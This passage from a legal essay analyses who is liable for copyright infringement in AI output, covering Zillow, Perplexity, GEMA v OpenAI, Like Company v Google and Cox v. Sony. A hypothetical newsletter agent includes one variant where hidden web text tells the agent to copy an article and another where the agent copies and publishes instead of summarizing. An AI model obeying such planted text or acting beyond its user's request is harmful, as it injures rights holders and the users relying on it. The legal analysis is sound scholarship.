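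The other claim concerned Digs, a part of the site for people planning home improvements. Users could save pictures to personal boards, and the software queued some of them for Zillow's moderators, who chose which to tag so that others could search for them. A jury found that Zillow had directly infringed all 28,125 photographs at issue. The trial judge overturned the verdict for most of them but upheld it for 3,921 that moderators had selected and tagged and that Digs had displayed. Zillow did not appeal that finding of direct infringement but argued unsuccessfully that the use was fair.

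McKeown agreed with the trial judge that Zillow was not directly liable for another 2,093 photographs that users had saved and Digs had displayed but nobody had tagged. Zillow's software had automatically copied and resized these photographs, but only because users had saved them. Zillow was not directly liable merely because a moderator might choose one later.

Employees looked at users' photographs in both *LoopNet* and *Zillow*, but for different purposes. LoopNet's employees removed unsuitable pictures from those that brokers wanted to publish. Zillow's moderators chose pictures for a new, public use that the people who saved them had not requested. The control test explains this difference better than the button test, because employees at both companies gave a command that made pictures available to others.

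VHT petitioned the Supreme Court to review the decision, asking in part whether volition is the same as proximate cause or a less demanding standard (SCOTUSblog, *VHT Inc. v. Zillow Group Inc*). The Court declined the case in October 2019. VHT evidently considered proximate cause too hard to prove, whereas Clarida recommends it because it would reach people like Sagan.

### Denicola and the link to the copied work

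*Volition and Copyright Infringement* (Denicola, 2016) argues that the doctrine concerns neither volition nor causation in the usual sense. In tort law, a lack of volition excuses a person who moves while asleep, or whose hand someone else forces down on a button. Companies such as Netcom deliberately installed and ran their systems, so they acted with volition in that sense. A customer's involvement does not change this. Under a model statute that 47 states had adopted, a contract that a business's software makes with a customer can bind the business even if no employee knew of it, because the law treats the software as the business's tool.

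Denicola also thinks "causation" is misleading. Proximate cause usually concerns the link between a wrongful act and the claimant's injury. For example, it explains why a company can sue over a rival's false advertising but the company's landlord cannot. In *Netcom*, Judge Whyte faced the prior question of whether the defendant had committed the wrongful act at all. Newman accepted this distinction in *Polyvore* but still thought "causation" was the right word.

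For Denicola, the issue is how closely a system's owner is connected to the particular work the system copied. Selecting the work is enough but not required, since course-pack copy shops are liable for copying works they did not select. A decision by a human employee is also enough but not required, since an automated service such as Netflix would be liable for streaming an unlicensed film.

In Denicola's reading, courts tend to find no volition when a company could have prevented the infringement only by policing its individual customers. Netcom would have had to check everything that passed through its servers, but Netflix can avoid infringement by licensing its catalogue. Congress made a similar choice in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, whose protections do not depend on a service monitoring its users. Asking whether a company would have had to police its customers is also more useful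 than asking who "made" the copy, which Denicola considers largely a way of stating the conclusion.

### Whether there can be more than one maker

A 2026 post on the copyright blog Copyhype cites Denicola in support of a harsher view than his own, that volitional conduct is at best an unnecessary synonym for proximate causation and an imprecise application of it. Its main objection is that the doctrine assumes a single cause, so courts ask who acted last and ignore the companies that designed, built and ran the system and may profit from the copying.

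General tort law makes no such assumption. Clarida quotes New York's standard jury instructions, under which a person's act is a cause of an injury if it was a "substantial factor" in bringing it about. A minor cause can qualify if it is more than slight or trivial, and several people's acts can qualify at once. In a 1994 New York case, a driver and his passenger chased a drunk driver, who died in the pursuit. The passenger argued that he was not responsible because he had not been driving. The court refused to dismiss the claim against him because there was evidence that he took an active part in the chase. Clarida would treat Sagan the same way.

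Defenders of the doctrine answer that the other participants can still face secondary liability claims. Justice Scalia made this argument in *Aereo*, and Walker repeated it in *Polyvore*. Copyhype replies that the argument depends on effective secondary liability, which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Cox v. Sony* in 2026.

The doctrine also need not assume a single cause. Denicola cites a 1931 Supreme Court decision about a hotel that relayed a radio station's unlicensed broadcast to its rooms. The Court saw no reason why the station and the hotel could not both be liable. Under the control test, an operator and a user can likewise both be liable, so the objection applies mainly to the button test. Still, courts often write as though they must choose. In *Cablevision*, the Second Circuit asked whether the company's role was large enough to "displace the customer" as the maker, although it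 left open whether both could be directly liable.

Replacing volition with proximate cause would also be difficult, because users usually act after the company has built its system. Clarida treats users as intervening causes that relieve the company of responsibility, and thinks this explains *Netcom* and *Cablevision*. But the New York instruction on intervening causes relieves a defendant only if a reasonable person would not have foreseen the other person's act as a probable consequence. Another post on Copyhype illustrates the general tort rule with a person who leaves out combustible material that someone else sets alight. The first person is still a proximate cause of the fire if the second person's act was foreseeable.

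Cablevision built its service for customers to record television programmes, so it must have foreseen that they would. An ordinary foreseeability test might therefore have made the company liable. Courts that adopt the causation test must either accept broader liability or, as Newman suggested, adapt tort principles to copyright.

### Goranin's jury instruction and a developer's precautions

Aleksander Goranin's *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the causation test to AI. He interprets the doctrine as a response to the harsh *MAI v. Peak* rule on copies in a computer's memory. In his view, courts needed a way to exclude people from liability when their connection to the infringement was too weak, and the test they developed amounts to proximate cause. The Copyright Society's panel *Volitional Conduct and Algorithms*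 (2025), which included Goranin, described the requirement the same way.

Goranin proposes a jury instruction for generative AI cases. He thinks volitional conduct can help courts and juries frame these cases, alongside fair use and secondary liability, but does not expect it to decide them by itself. Judges decided *Netcom*, *LoopNet* and *Cablevision* without a trial, but direct infringement went to a jury in *MP3tunes* and *Zillow*. Under New York's general instructions, jurors would consider whether each defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the copying and whether a later, unforeseeable act relieved that defendant of responsibility. *Zillow* shows why careful wording matters. The verdict form contained broad questions about whether VHT had proved direct infringement and for how many photographs. The jurors found that Zillow had infringed all 28,125, and the judge then had to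 separate the photographs that Zillow's moderators had tagged from those that only users had handled.

Goranin also considers how a developer's precautions might affect the analysis. Reasonable care is no defence to a strict liability claim, but precautions can be evidence of who caused a copy, as with Zillow's rules for choosing between versions of a photograph. If a developer trains a model not to reproduce articles and a user gets around that training, the precaution makes the user's responsibility clearer. It helps the developer less if the model copies an article when the user has not tried to get around the training. On Denicola's approach, choosing not to use a filter that blocks long passages of copied text might even count against a developer, because the developer could have prevented the copying without monitoring its customers.

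In practice, jurors may give precautions more weight than strict liability suggests. Clarida describes a study in which people read about a university department where staff were allowed to take pens from a bowl but professors were not. A professor and a staff member each took one at the same moment, leaving none for someone who needed to write down an important message. Most people held the professor responsible, and in follow-up studies they did so even when the staff member had taken the last pen. If jurors judge who caused a copy in the same way, they will be more likely to see a developer as the cause if it ignored a known problem than if it tried to fix the problem.

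### The newsletter example under the three tests

The button test is hard to apply to an agent because it is unclear what the button is. The writer's request started the task, but the model gave the command to publish. The writer made the copy in every variant if the request is the button, but no person pressed the button in any variant if it is the publishing command. Clarida worries that defendants will argue that the publishing command is the button, leaving an infringement with no direct infringer. The table gives the most likely results, assuming the claim concerns the published copy.

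| Variant | Button test | Causation test | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the writer said to copy | Writer | Writer, possibly with others | Writer |
| 2: the writer asked for a summary | Writer or no one | Developer or deployer, if the copying was foreseeable | Uncertain |
| 3: the deployer told the agent to reproduce sources | Writer or no one | Deployer | Probably the deployer |
| 4: hidden text told the agent to copy | Writer, page author or no one | Page author, possibly with the developer and deployer | Page author |

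Variant 1 is the easiest because the writer chose the article and ordered the copying. The button test also points to the writer if a court treats the instruction as a command to a machine, as in *Cablevision*, rather than an order to an employee, as in *ABKCO*.

In variant 4, the page's author selected the article and instigated the copying, which satisfies the control test. The causation test could also reach the developer and deployer if a court found it foreseeable that hidden text would mislead the agent. That would matter to the newspaper if it could not find the page's author.

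The writer in variant 2 selected the article but asked for a summary of it. Under the causation test, the newspaper would have a reasonable claim against the developer if the developer knew that its model sometimes copied articles when users requested summaries. The deployer might share responsibility because it let the agent publish without approval. The writer's request was also a factual cause, but a writer with no warning of the problem could argue that the copying was unforeseeable.

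The control test gives no obvious answer in variant 2. Neither company selected the article, and both could say they merely operated a general system. The newspaper's best reply comes from Walker's opinion in *Polyvore*, which suggests that the operator may be responsible for a copy the user did not request. Pooler's emphasis on whether the machine was a passive agent might also help the newspaper, since this agent did something other than what its user asked. But neither judge considered a system that had misunderstood or disobeyed an instruction, and Walker's reasoning does not settle whether the developer or the deployer would count as the operator.

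In variant 3, the button test seems to miss the deployer, who had the most influence over the copying. The deployer wrote the instruction to reproduce sources at length but gave no command about this article. The causation test supports holding the deployer responsible, because extensive copying was the natural result of its instruction, which the writer knew nothing about.

The deployer is probably responsible under the control test too, because telling an agent to reproduce its sources goes beyond operating it in general. The deployer could reply that Scalia required conduct directed at the claimant's own work, and that it had never heard of this article. *MP3tunes* weakens that reply, because the company in that case had not chosen individual album covers either, but had designed its software to fetch whichever cover matched a user's song. Denicola's practical rule also favours the newspaper,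 because the deployer could have prevented the copying by changing its own instruction, without monitoring users.

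## Who makes an AI system's output, the user or the provider

In the copying cases that came before generative AI, a user either supplied the protected work or picked it from a schedule. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has no copy of the work and may not know it exists. If the answer repeats a newspaper article, the words came through the provider's system. AI companies have argued to judges in New York and Munich that the user still made the copy by asking for it, and the argument has also reached the European Union's highest court.

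### Where the copied words come from

One source of an AI system's output is the model's training. A developer trains a language model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well across a very large collection of text. The model can learn some passages so closely that it reproduces them at length, which researchers call memorization. The user did not supply such a passage, and the developer may not know the model can produce it.

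The other source is the web. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system receives a question, finds relevant pages, adds their text to the question and passes both to a model, which writes the answer. The "answer engine" of the AI company Perplexity works this way. One of the company's examples is a user who asks how many Vermeer paintings exist.

When a customer puts a page on a photocopier, the machine copies that page. When a user asks an answer engine how many Vermeers exist, the system might take the number from a museum, an encyclopedia or a newspaper review, and it might state the number in a sentence or repeat a whole paragraph. The user asked only for a fact, which copyright does not protect, so any protected wording in the answer is there because of how the system works. But a user can also name an article and ask for its full text, which is much closer to using a photocopier.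 Much of the disagreement about AI output is over which of these two requests a court should have in mind.

### Perplexity's argument from Cablevision

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its dictionary publisher, Merriam-Webster, sued Perplexity in a Manhattan federal court in September 2025. Britannica (2025) alleged that Perplexity's answers substitute for publishers' pages and deprive publishers of the visits they depend on for revenue. The *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* brought similar cases that December. The New York Times (2025) alleged that Perplexity's crawlers, programs that fetch web pages, copy articles at the input stage to build a search index and to give the model material for an answer. It also alleged that the answers repeat the articles at the output stage.

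Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the two newspapers' direct infringement claims about output, but not those about input. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed in April, relies mainly on *Cablevision*, which binds the trial courts in New York and treated the customer as the maker of each recording. Perplexity argues that its connection to the copying is weaker than Cablevision's, because its general-purpose tool does not exist to produce perfect copies of newspaper articles. It also argues that only the user acts between the prompt and the answer, because the engine runs automatically once the user presses the button.

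Perplexity also objected to the prompts in the complaints. Some were requests for an article's first five paragraphs or for "exact passages". Others were instructions to Sonar, an interface through which other companies' software can use Perplexity's system, to provide the contents of a particular article. Perplexity suspects that the newspapers or their lawyers wrote these prompts, and it calls this "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour the proximate cause of any copying. The newspapers gave details for only eleven registered works, six from the *Tribune* and five from the *Times*, although the *Tribune* listed 3,245 registrations and the *Times* alleged that Perplexity had infringed millions of works. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reports that Perplexity had already complained of "atypical usage" in its motion against Britannica.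 Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports that, in a case brought by CNN, Perplexity has since told a court that it is not liable for automated responses to prompts.

It matters who typed the prompts because, if the prompter makes the copy and the *Times* was the prompter, the *Times* lawfully copied its own article. Whether the prompts were typical matters less under the button test, since a user who types an unusual prompt is still requesting the output. It matters more under the causation test, which depends partly on what was foreseeable. Some of the prompts were ordinary, though. Two were requests for a detailed summary of an article, which is an everyday use of a chatbot, and two were queries that included an article's title.

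*MP3tunes*, the case about automatically fetched album covers, is a harder problem for Perplexity. In the first version of its motion, from February 2026, Perplexity said that the system in *MP3tunes* had retrieved protected material "without a user request". In April the company changed this to "without a specific user request". The new wording is more accurate, because users had uploaded the songs that triggered the search, but it narrows Perplexity's defence. A person who asks about yesterday's election has not requested any specific article. If the answer repeats three paragraphs from the *Times*, those paragraphs are more like the album covers than like a programme that a Cablevision customer chose to record.

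So *Cablevision* best fits the prompts that Perplexity calls atypical, and it fits ordinary questions badly. The newspapers allege that answers often contain verbatim passages, particularly when users ask about something the papers have reported. Perplexity replies that fewer than a dozen engineered examples cannot support this. That is a reasonable objection to the claim about how often this happens, but it does not settle who made the copy when an ordinary question does produce one.

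### The publishers' answer

In their May 2026 opposition, the newspapers wrote that Perplexity itself "scraped, crawled, copied, and curated" their content for use in its outputs, according to MLex's *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI* (2026). To support their secondary liability claims, they also said Perplexity had encouraged users to "skip the links". Moreno (2026), in *NYT, Tribune Say Perplexity Can't Fault Users For Bot Outputs*, reports their argument that the company cannot blame users for a system it built with copied news. In effect, the newspapers treat Perplexity's design choices as volitional conduct before any user typed a prompt.

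Britannica had made a similar argument six months earlier. According to MLex's *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims against Perplexity* (2025), Britannica accused Perplexity of presenting its technology in separate pieces and argued that copying inputs and generating outputs are parts of one integrated system.

Perplexity's own brief gives this argument some support. It describes the input claims as concerning Perplexity's own alleged volitional acts. But in the *Times*'s account, those acts include fetching articles in real time, after a user has submitted a question. If Perplexity makes the copy that its software fetches, it needs to explain why the user alone makes the copy that its software writes a few seconds later. It can point to *Cablevision*, where the Second Circuit attributed the buffering to the company and the recordings to its customers.

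Design alone cannot be enough either, because Cablevision designed its recorder too. The newspapers' better argument is that Perplexity selects the material. Cablevision's customers picked the programmes to record, but Perplexity's system selects the pages used for an answer, and the company advertises that it draws on "top-tier sources". Justice Scalia thought Netflix was responsible for its films because it had chosen them. Perplexity could reply that ranking pages from the whole web is more like running a search engine than assembling a catalogue, and that such ranking is part of the system's general operation, which does not count as control under *Zillow*. The cases also differ in permission, since Cablevision had licences to carry the channels its customers recorded, whereas the newspapers say they never agreed to Perplexity's use of their articles.

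Neither judge appears to have ruled on the motions by early December 2026. Law360's page for the case before Judge Preska, *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), lists no coverage after the newspapers' opposition in May. Its page for the case before Judge Rochon, *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, lists none after Perplexity's motion of November 2025. Perplexity noted that Judge Stein, who is hearing the *Times*'s older case against OpenAI and Microsoft, had not had to consider the volition argument. The first decision on it could therefore influence many other cases about AI output.

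The decision has become more important since Perplexity first filed. In February the company wrote that the newspapers' secondary liability claims at least used the correct legal framework, though it wanted the court to dismiss those too. In March the Supreme Court narrowed contributory infringement in *Cox v. Sony*, and in April Perplexity used that ruling to argue that the contributory claims also fail.

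### The song lyrics in GEMA v OpenAI

A German court had by then rejected OpenAI's argument that the user makes ChatGPT's output, and is responsible for it, because the output would not exist without the user's prompt. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced when users asked for them.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible rather than the user. The court found that the lyrics could be reproduced from the models' parameters and that memorizing them was itself copying. It treated the lyrics in the chatbot's answers as further copies. It held OpenAI responsible for what the models had memorized because the company had selected the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture. The prompts had been simple, and in the court's view the models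 had largely determined the content of the answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

The prompts in *GEMA* were simple but specific, naming a song and asking for its words. Perplexity would regard such a prompt as the clearest possible case of the user making the output. The Munich court considered that the user had contributed a title and OpenAI's model had contributed all the protected words. Its emphasis on the prompts' simplicity leaves room for a different result where a user works hard to extract a text, for example by getting around a safeguard or by pasting in half of the lyrics and asking for the rest.

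The reasoning is strongest for memorized text, such as the lyrics OpenAI had in its model before any user asked for them. A system that retrieves a page only after receiving a question has no such copy in advance, unless the page is already in the provider's index.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

*Like Company v Google* concerns retrieval. Like Company runs Hungarian websites, including one that covers news from around Lake Balaton. In July 2023 that site published an article about the singer Kozsó's plan to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. An unknown user later asked Google's chatbot for a summary of the site's article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the summary gave the dimensions of a special pool and described public criticism, neither of which was in the article.

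Like Company sued under a right EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications. It did not claim copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The fourth, as summarized by the French firm DDG, is whether the provider is responsible when a chatbot reproduces protected content after a user quotes or refers to the publication in a prompt.

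Google told the Hungarian court that the chatbot could display a modified version of an article if the user had already supplied the original. But this user had supplied only the site's name and the story's subject. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* concludes that the chatbot almost certainly searched Google's index for the site's content and summarized what it found. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, complained that the referral mixed up chatbots, language models and search engines, and urged the Court to be cautious.

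An Advocate General independently proposes a solution before the Court's judges decide a case. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar (2026) advised the Court to set aside the questions about training as hypothetical and concentrate on the chatbot's answers. In his view, the press publishers' right protects an article's form of expression but not its facts. A chatbot's use of an article can infringe if the system got around a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer follows the article's expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

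Szpunar then considered whether the provider carries out these acts. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he concluded that the provider is responsible if the acts are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

Both conditions concern how the provider set up and runs its service, not who typed the prompt or how it was worded. The countermeasures condition resembles the CJEU's 2021 ruling on YouTube, under which a platform that knows in general that users upload infringing videos can itself infringe if it does not take reasonable technical measures against them. Precautions therefore matter much more in Szpunar's approach than in Goranin's account of American law, where they are evidence of who caused a copy. For Szpunar, a provider with effective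 measures could avoid responsibility altogether, unless the infringing use is part of its business model.

The meaning of "inherent" will probably cause the most argument. Retrieving articles and answering from them is plainly inherent in a service like Perplexity's. But in Szpunar's view that use is not always an infringement, and Perplexity denies designing its engine to repeat its sources word for word. If the infringing use must itself be inherent, a provider whose system only occasionally copies an article's wording might not meet that condition. The outcome would then depend on the provider's countermeasures, such as a filter that compares a draft answer with the retrieved page.

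The opinion does not bind the CJEU, whose judges have begun their deliberations. They may not need to settle who made the summary, because Szpunar thought that Like Company's one example did not appear to meet the test for infringement. After their judgment, the Hungarian court will still have to decide the dispute.

### Google's AI summaries as Google's own statements

In another German case, a Munich court held Google liable in June 2026 for false statements in its AI summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google said it would appeal, according to London Freelance's *Google is liable as publisher of 'AI' output*, an item on a journalists' union website.

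An ordinary search result shows what somebody else wrote, whereas an AI summary is new text composed by the search company's system. It is especially hard to hold the user responsible for a false statement, because the prompt explains why the system gave an answer but not why the answer was wrong. The person who asked about the dolphins chose the article but did not ask the system to invent a pool.

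The same website reported a CJEU statement from that month about EU law's protection for hosting services. A hosting service can avoid liability for information it stores at a user's request only if it neither knows about nor controls that information. A provider would have difficulty claiming this protection for an AI summary, because the user stored nothing.

The ruling does not settle who makes a copy, because a company can be the author of a false sentence under one area of law without being the maker of a copied sentence under another. But a provider that accepts the summary as its own statement would find it awkward to argue that the same text is a copy made by the user.

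### How the reasons compare

The table sets out the three disputes about copying.

| Dispute | Source of the text | What the prompt identified | Who is responsible for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | The model's training | A song, with a request for its words | OpenAI |
| *Like Company v Google* | Almost certainly live retrieval | A website and a story, with a request for a summary | Google, if Szpunar's conditions apply; judgment to come |
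| Perplexity cases | Live retrieval | In the main examples, an article, with a request for its text or a summary | Undecided |

The user picked the work in all three disputes. Scalia treats selection as what matters most, so on his view the user has a large share of the responsibility in each. The German judges gave more weight to who had made the protected words available to the system. Szpunar asked what the provider had built and what it had done to prevent infringement. Only Perplexity's argument makes the specificity of the prompt decisive.

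The legal rules differ too. An American court must find a direct infringer, and if it decides that this is the user, the plaintiff may have only a weak secondary claim against the provider. Szpunar was interpreting a right that applies to online use by service providers, so its wording is already directed at companies such as Google. His answer offers a way of judging providers that is less severe than holding them liable for everything their systems can be made to produce, though it does not show how a New York court should read *Cablevision*.

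### The case for holding the prompter responsible

*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study of the *Like Company* case, argues that users, not providers, should be responsible for outputs. Google funded the study, which is a reason to read it with care, but there are good reasons for its position.

A provider usually cannot know why someone wants a text. A person who asks for a song's lyrics may have written them, be preparing a lesson on them, or want to print them on T-shirts. Copyright law can treat these uses differently, and only the user knows which one they intend. A provider that had to guess would probably refuse many lawful requests.

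Strict liability makes this problem worse. If an American court held the provider to be the maker of every output, a company that had done its best to build good safeguards would still be liable when a determined user defeated them. General-purpose tools can produce an enormous range of text, and the user's request does much to determine what they produce. It also seems unfair to let someone who asks for a complete article, knowing that a newspaper sells it, blame the software.

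These arguments are persuasive when the user knows which text they are requesting, but much weaker when a user asks for information and the system answers in someone else's words. A fluent paragraph does not look copied. Perplexity's links let a careful reader compare the answer with its sources, but that takes work the user was trying to avoid by asking. The provider's software has both the sources and the answer when it writes the answer, and can compare them automatically. The comparison is harder for memorized text because the training collection is so large, but the user cannot make it at all.

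Under the causation and control tests, a court can treat both the user who requests an article's full text and the provider whose system finds and reproduces it as makers of the copy. Perplexity's reading of *Cablevision* does not allow for that.

Agents further weaken the case for holding the prompter responsible. A chatbot user sees the answer first, and publishing it is a separate act that the user can fairly be held responsible for. In the newsletter example, the agent published the item before anyone had read it, so the writer's only act was the request. That request is still enough to make the writer responsible in variant 1, where the writer asked for a copy. In variant 2, the writer asked for a summary, much as the user did in *Like Company*, and had no chance to notice that the agent had copied the article instead.

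A court applying Szpunar's conditions to variant 2 would look at whatever measures the provider had taken against copying. The conditions fit the deployer in variant 3 even better, because its standing instruction to reproduce sources at length made copying part of the service. In variant 4 a court would have to decide whether training a model to ignore hidden instructions is an effective measure when it sometimes fails. But Google, OpenAI and Perplexity each appeared in these cases as the provider of the whole service. Where one company trained the model and another configured the agent, neither Szpunar's conditions nor the reasoning in *GEMA* determines which of them should have prevented the copying.

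## Secondary liability and the case with no direct wrongdoer

Even if American courts decide that the user makes an AI system's output, the provider could still be liable for helping the user infringe. Judges who applied the volitional conduct doctrine counted on this, including Judge Whyte in *Netcom* and Justice Scalia in his *Aereo* dissent. But in March 2026 the Supreme Court sharply narrowed contributory infringement. If neither the provider nor the user made the copy, there may also be no direct infringement for the provider to have contributed to.

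### Contributory and vicarious liability

The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so courts developed the rules themselves. A defendant is vicariously liable for an infringement, even without knowing about it, if the defendant profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the example of the owner of a venue where musicians perform songs without permission.

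Contributory liability depends on what the defendant knew or intended. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces it to a 1911 Supreme Court case about a short film of *Ben-Hur*. The Kalem Company made the film without permission from the novel's publisher and sold it to dealers. The infringement happened when theatres showed the film, but Kalem was liable because it had advertised the film for that purpose. In 1971 the Second Circuit stated the rule that a person who knows of an infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is liable. Lower courts used this rule for half a century.

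In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax home video recorder because its customers recorded television programmes. Five of the nine justices held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses. Recording a programme to watch later was such a use. Some copyright owners, including the children's television host Fred Rogers, did not object to it, and the majority thought it was fair use even when the owner did object.

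*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned software that let people exchange files directly between their computers. The software too had lawful uses, and the Ninth Circuit thought that this protected the two companies that distributed it. The Supreme Court disagreed because there was separate evidence that the companies wanted people to infringe. They had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after losing in court. They had not tried to filter out infringing files, and their advertising revenue grew with use of the software. The Court called this inducement, but added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself.

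### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony Music and other record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address from which someone had illegally shared music. Cox sent warnings, suspended accounts and, after 13 notices, could end a subscription. In that period it ended 32 subscriptions for infringement and hundreds of thousands for non-payment, according to the opinion on FindLaw. A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit overturned the vicarious finding because subscribers paid Cox the same flat fee whether or not they infringed, but upheld the contributory finding because Cox had continued to serve people it knew were infringing.

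All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A claimant can now prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement through specific acts, as in *Grokster*, or that the service is "tailored to infringement", meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that customers infringe and failing to stop them is not enough. The Court had declined to review the vicarious claim, so vicarious liability is formally unchanged.

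Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting contributory liability to two categories. She would have kept other common-law theories, such as aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can be liable without wanting anyone shot. Cox lacked that kind of knowledge. A notice identified a connection but not its user, who could be anyone in a household or any of the thousands of customers of a smaller internet company that Cox supplied.

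An AI provider usually knows more than Cox did, since its own system processes each request and writes each answer. Sotomayor's test might therefore reach a provider that kept serving a customer who plainly used an agent to copy articles. Under the majority's test, the provider would not be liable unless it encouraged the copying or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Ochoa criticizes the majority for ignoring the difference between products and services. Sony had no further contact with a video recorder after selling it, whereas a service provider deals with its users continually and can learn what a particular user is doing.

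### Claims against AI companies before and after Cox

A few months earlier, two New York judges had applied a much easier test. Condé Nast, the *Guardian* and other publishers had sued Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models can search the web before answering. They attached 75 examples of the models' output. In one, the prompt "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter" produced eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article, almost unchanged.

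Cohere argued that the publishers had shown no infringement by real users, because the publishers' own investigators had typed the prompts. McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, found the examples sufficient at that early stage because Cohere promoted its product as a way to follow the news, so other people had probably asked similar questions. It was also enough that Cohere had reason to know of infringement in general. In December, Stein (2025) reached the same result in *Opinion & Order* on a claim against OpenAI by Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET and Mashable. Ziff Davis had pointed to widely publicized cases of copying and many examples of its own, and did not have to show that OpenAI knew about specific infringements.

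*Cox* overtook both rulings. In April 2026, Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026) dropped the music publishers' contributory and vicarious claims against Anthropic. The court had allowed those claims only the previous October, as Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025) reported. The publishers suing Cohere dropped their contributory claim in July, according to *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026), a post on the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. They dropped it even though Judge McMahon had also accepted their allegation of inducement, a theory that *Cox* still permits.

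In August Judge Stein permanently dismissed the newspapers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users, the same blog reports in *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The *New York Times* had proposed a different claim, that Microsoft built a computing platform to help OpenAI infringe by training on *Times* articles. This claim treats OpenAI, rather than its users, as the direct wrongdoer. Stein refused to allow it because the newspapers had not justified adding it so late.

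One contributory claim against an AI developer has survived. In that case, described in Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), authors alleged that Nvidia gave customers scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. Nvidia's AI platform has many lawful uses, but the judge considered only the scripts, which allegedly had no purpose except to speed up infringement. The judge also held that supplying them could count as inducement without any advertising. The vicarious claim failed, at least in its original form, because the authors had shown that Nvidia controlled its own tools but not that it could stop customers from infringing. A claimant suing over an AI agent might likewise do better to target a single feature, such as a tool for republishing subscribers-only articles, than the whole agent.

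### More pressure on direct liability

Direct infringement requires no intent, so copyright owners now have a strong reason to argue that the provider made the copy. Copyhype quotes the law professor Guy Rub's prediction that they will rely more on direct liability, and the attorney Aaron Moss's view that volitional conduct may shape the coming litigation over AI output. Copyhype itself would place direct liability on whoever could avoid the infringement at the lowest cost, and adds that the DMCA would still protect services that meet its conditions. According to Band (2026), Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, thinks Congress may need to correct *Cox v. Sony*.

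Others welcome the decision. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, concede that the majority misdescribed earlier cases and "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", but think it reached the right result. In their view, lower courts had no coherent basis for holding internet providers liable for passively carrying data. A power company is not liable for serving a customer who announces a plan to pirate films, and neither is a shop that sells the customer a network cable. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, also praises the Court for focusing liability on those most responsible for the harm.

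This defence of *Cox* is convincing for companies that only carry data, but it gives little support to an AI provider, whose system finds the article and writes the answer. A person can agree with Cotropia and Gibson about *Cox* and still think such a provider makes copies itself. The better objection to Copyhype's proposal is that courts should not widen direct liability merely to restore claims the Supreme Court has just rejected. They would need a reason to think the provider did the copying.

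### How a model's choice could leave nobody liable

Ronald Mann, a law professor, expects defendants to cite *Cox* in disputes about "errant AI actors" that nobody intentionally designed to stray, as he writes in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* (2026). In those disputes a defendant could put together an argument that nobody is liable:

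1. Secondary liability requires a direct infringer.
2. A user who asked for something lawful did not make the infringing copy.
3. A provider that merely ran an automatic system did not make it either.
4. The model chose to copy, but it is not a legal person and so cannot infringe.

If all four statements are true, there was no direct infringer, and nobody can be liable for helping one.

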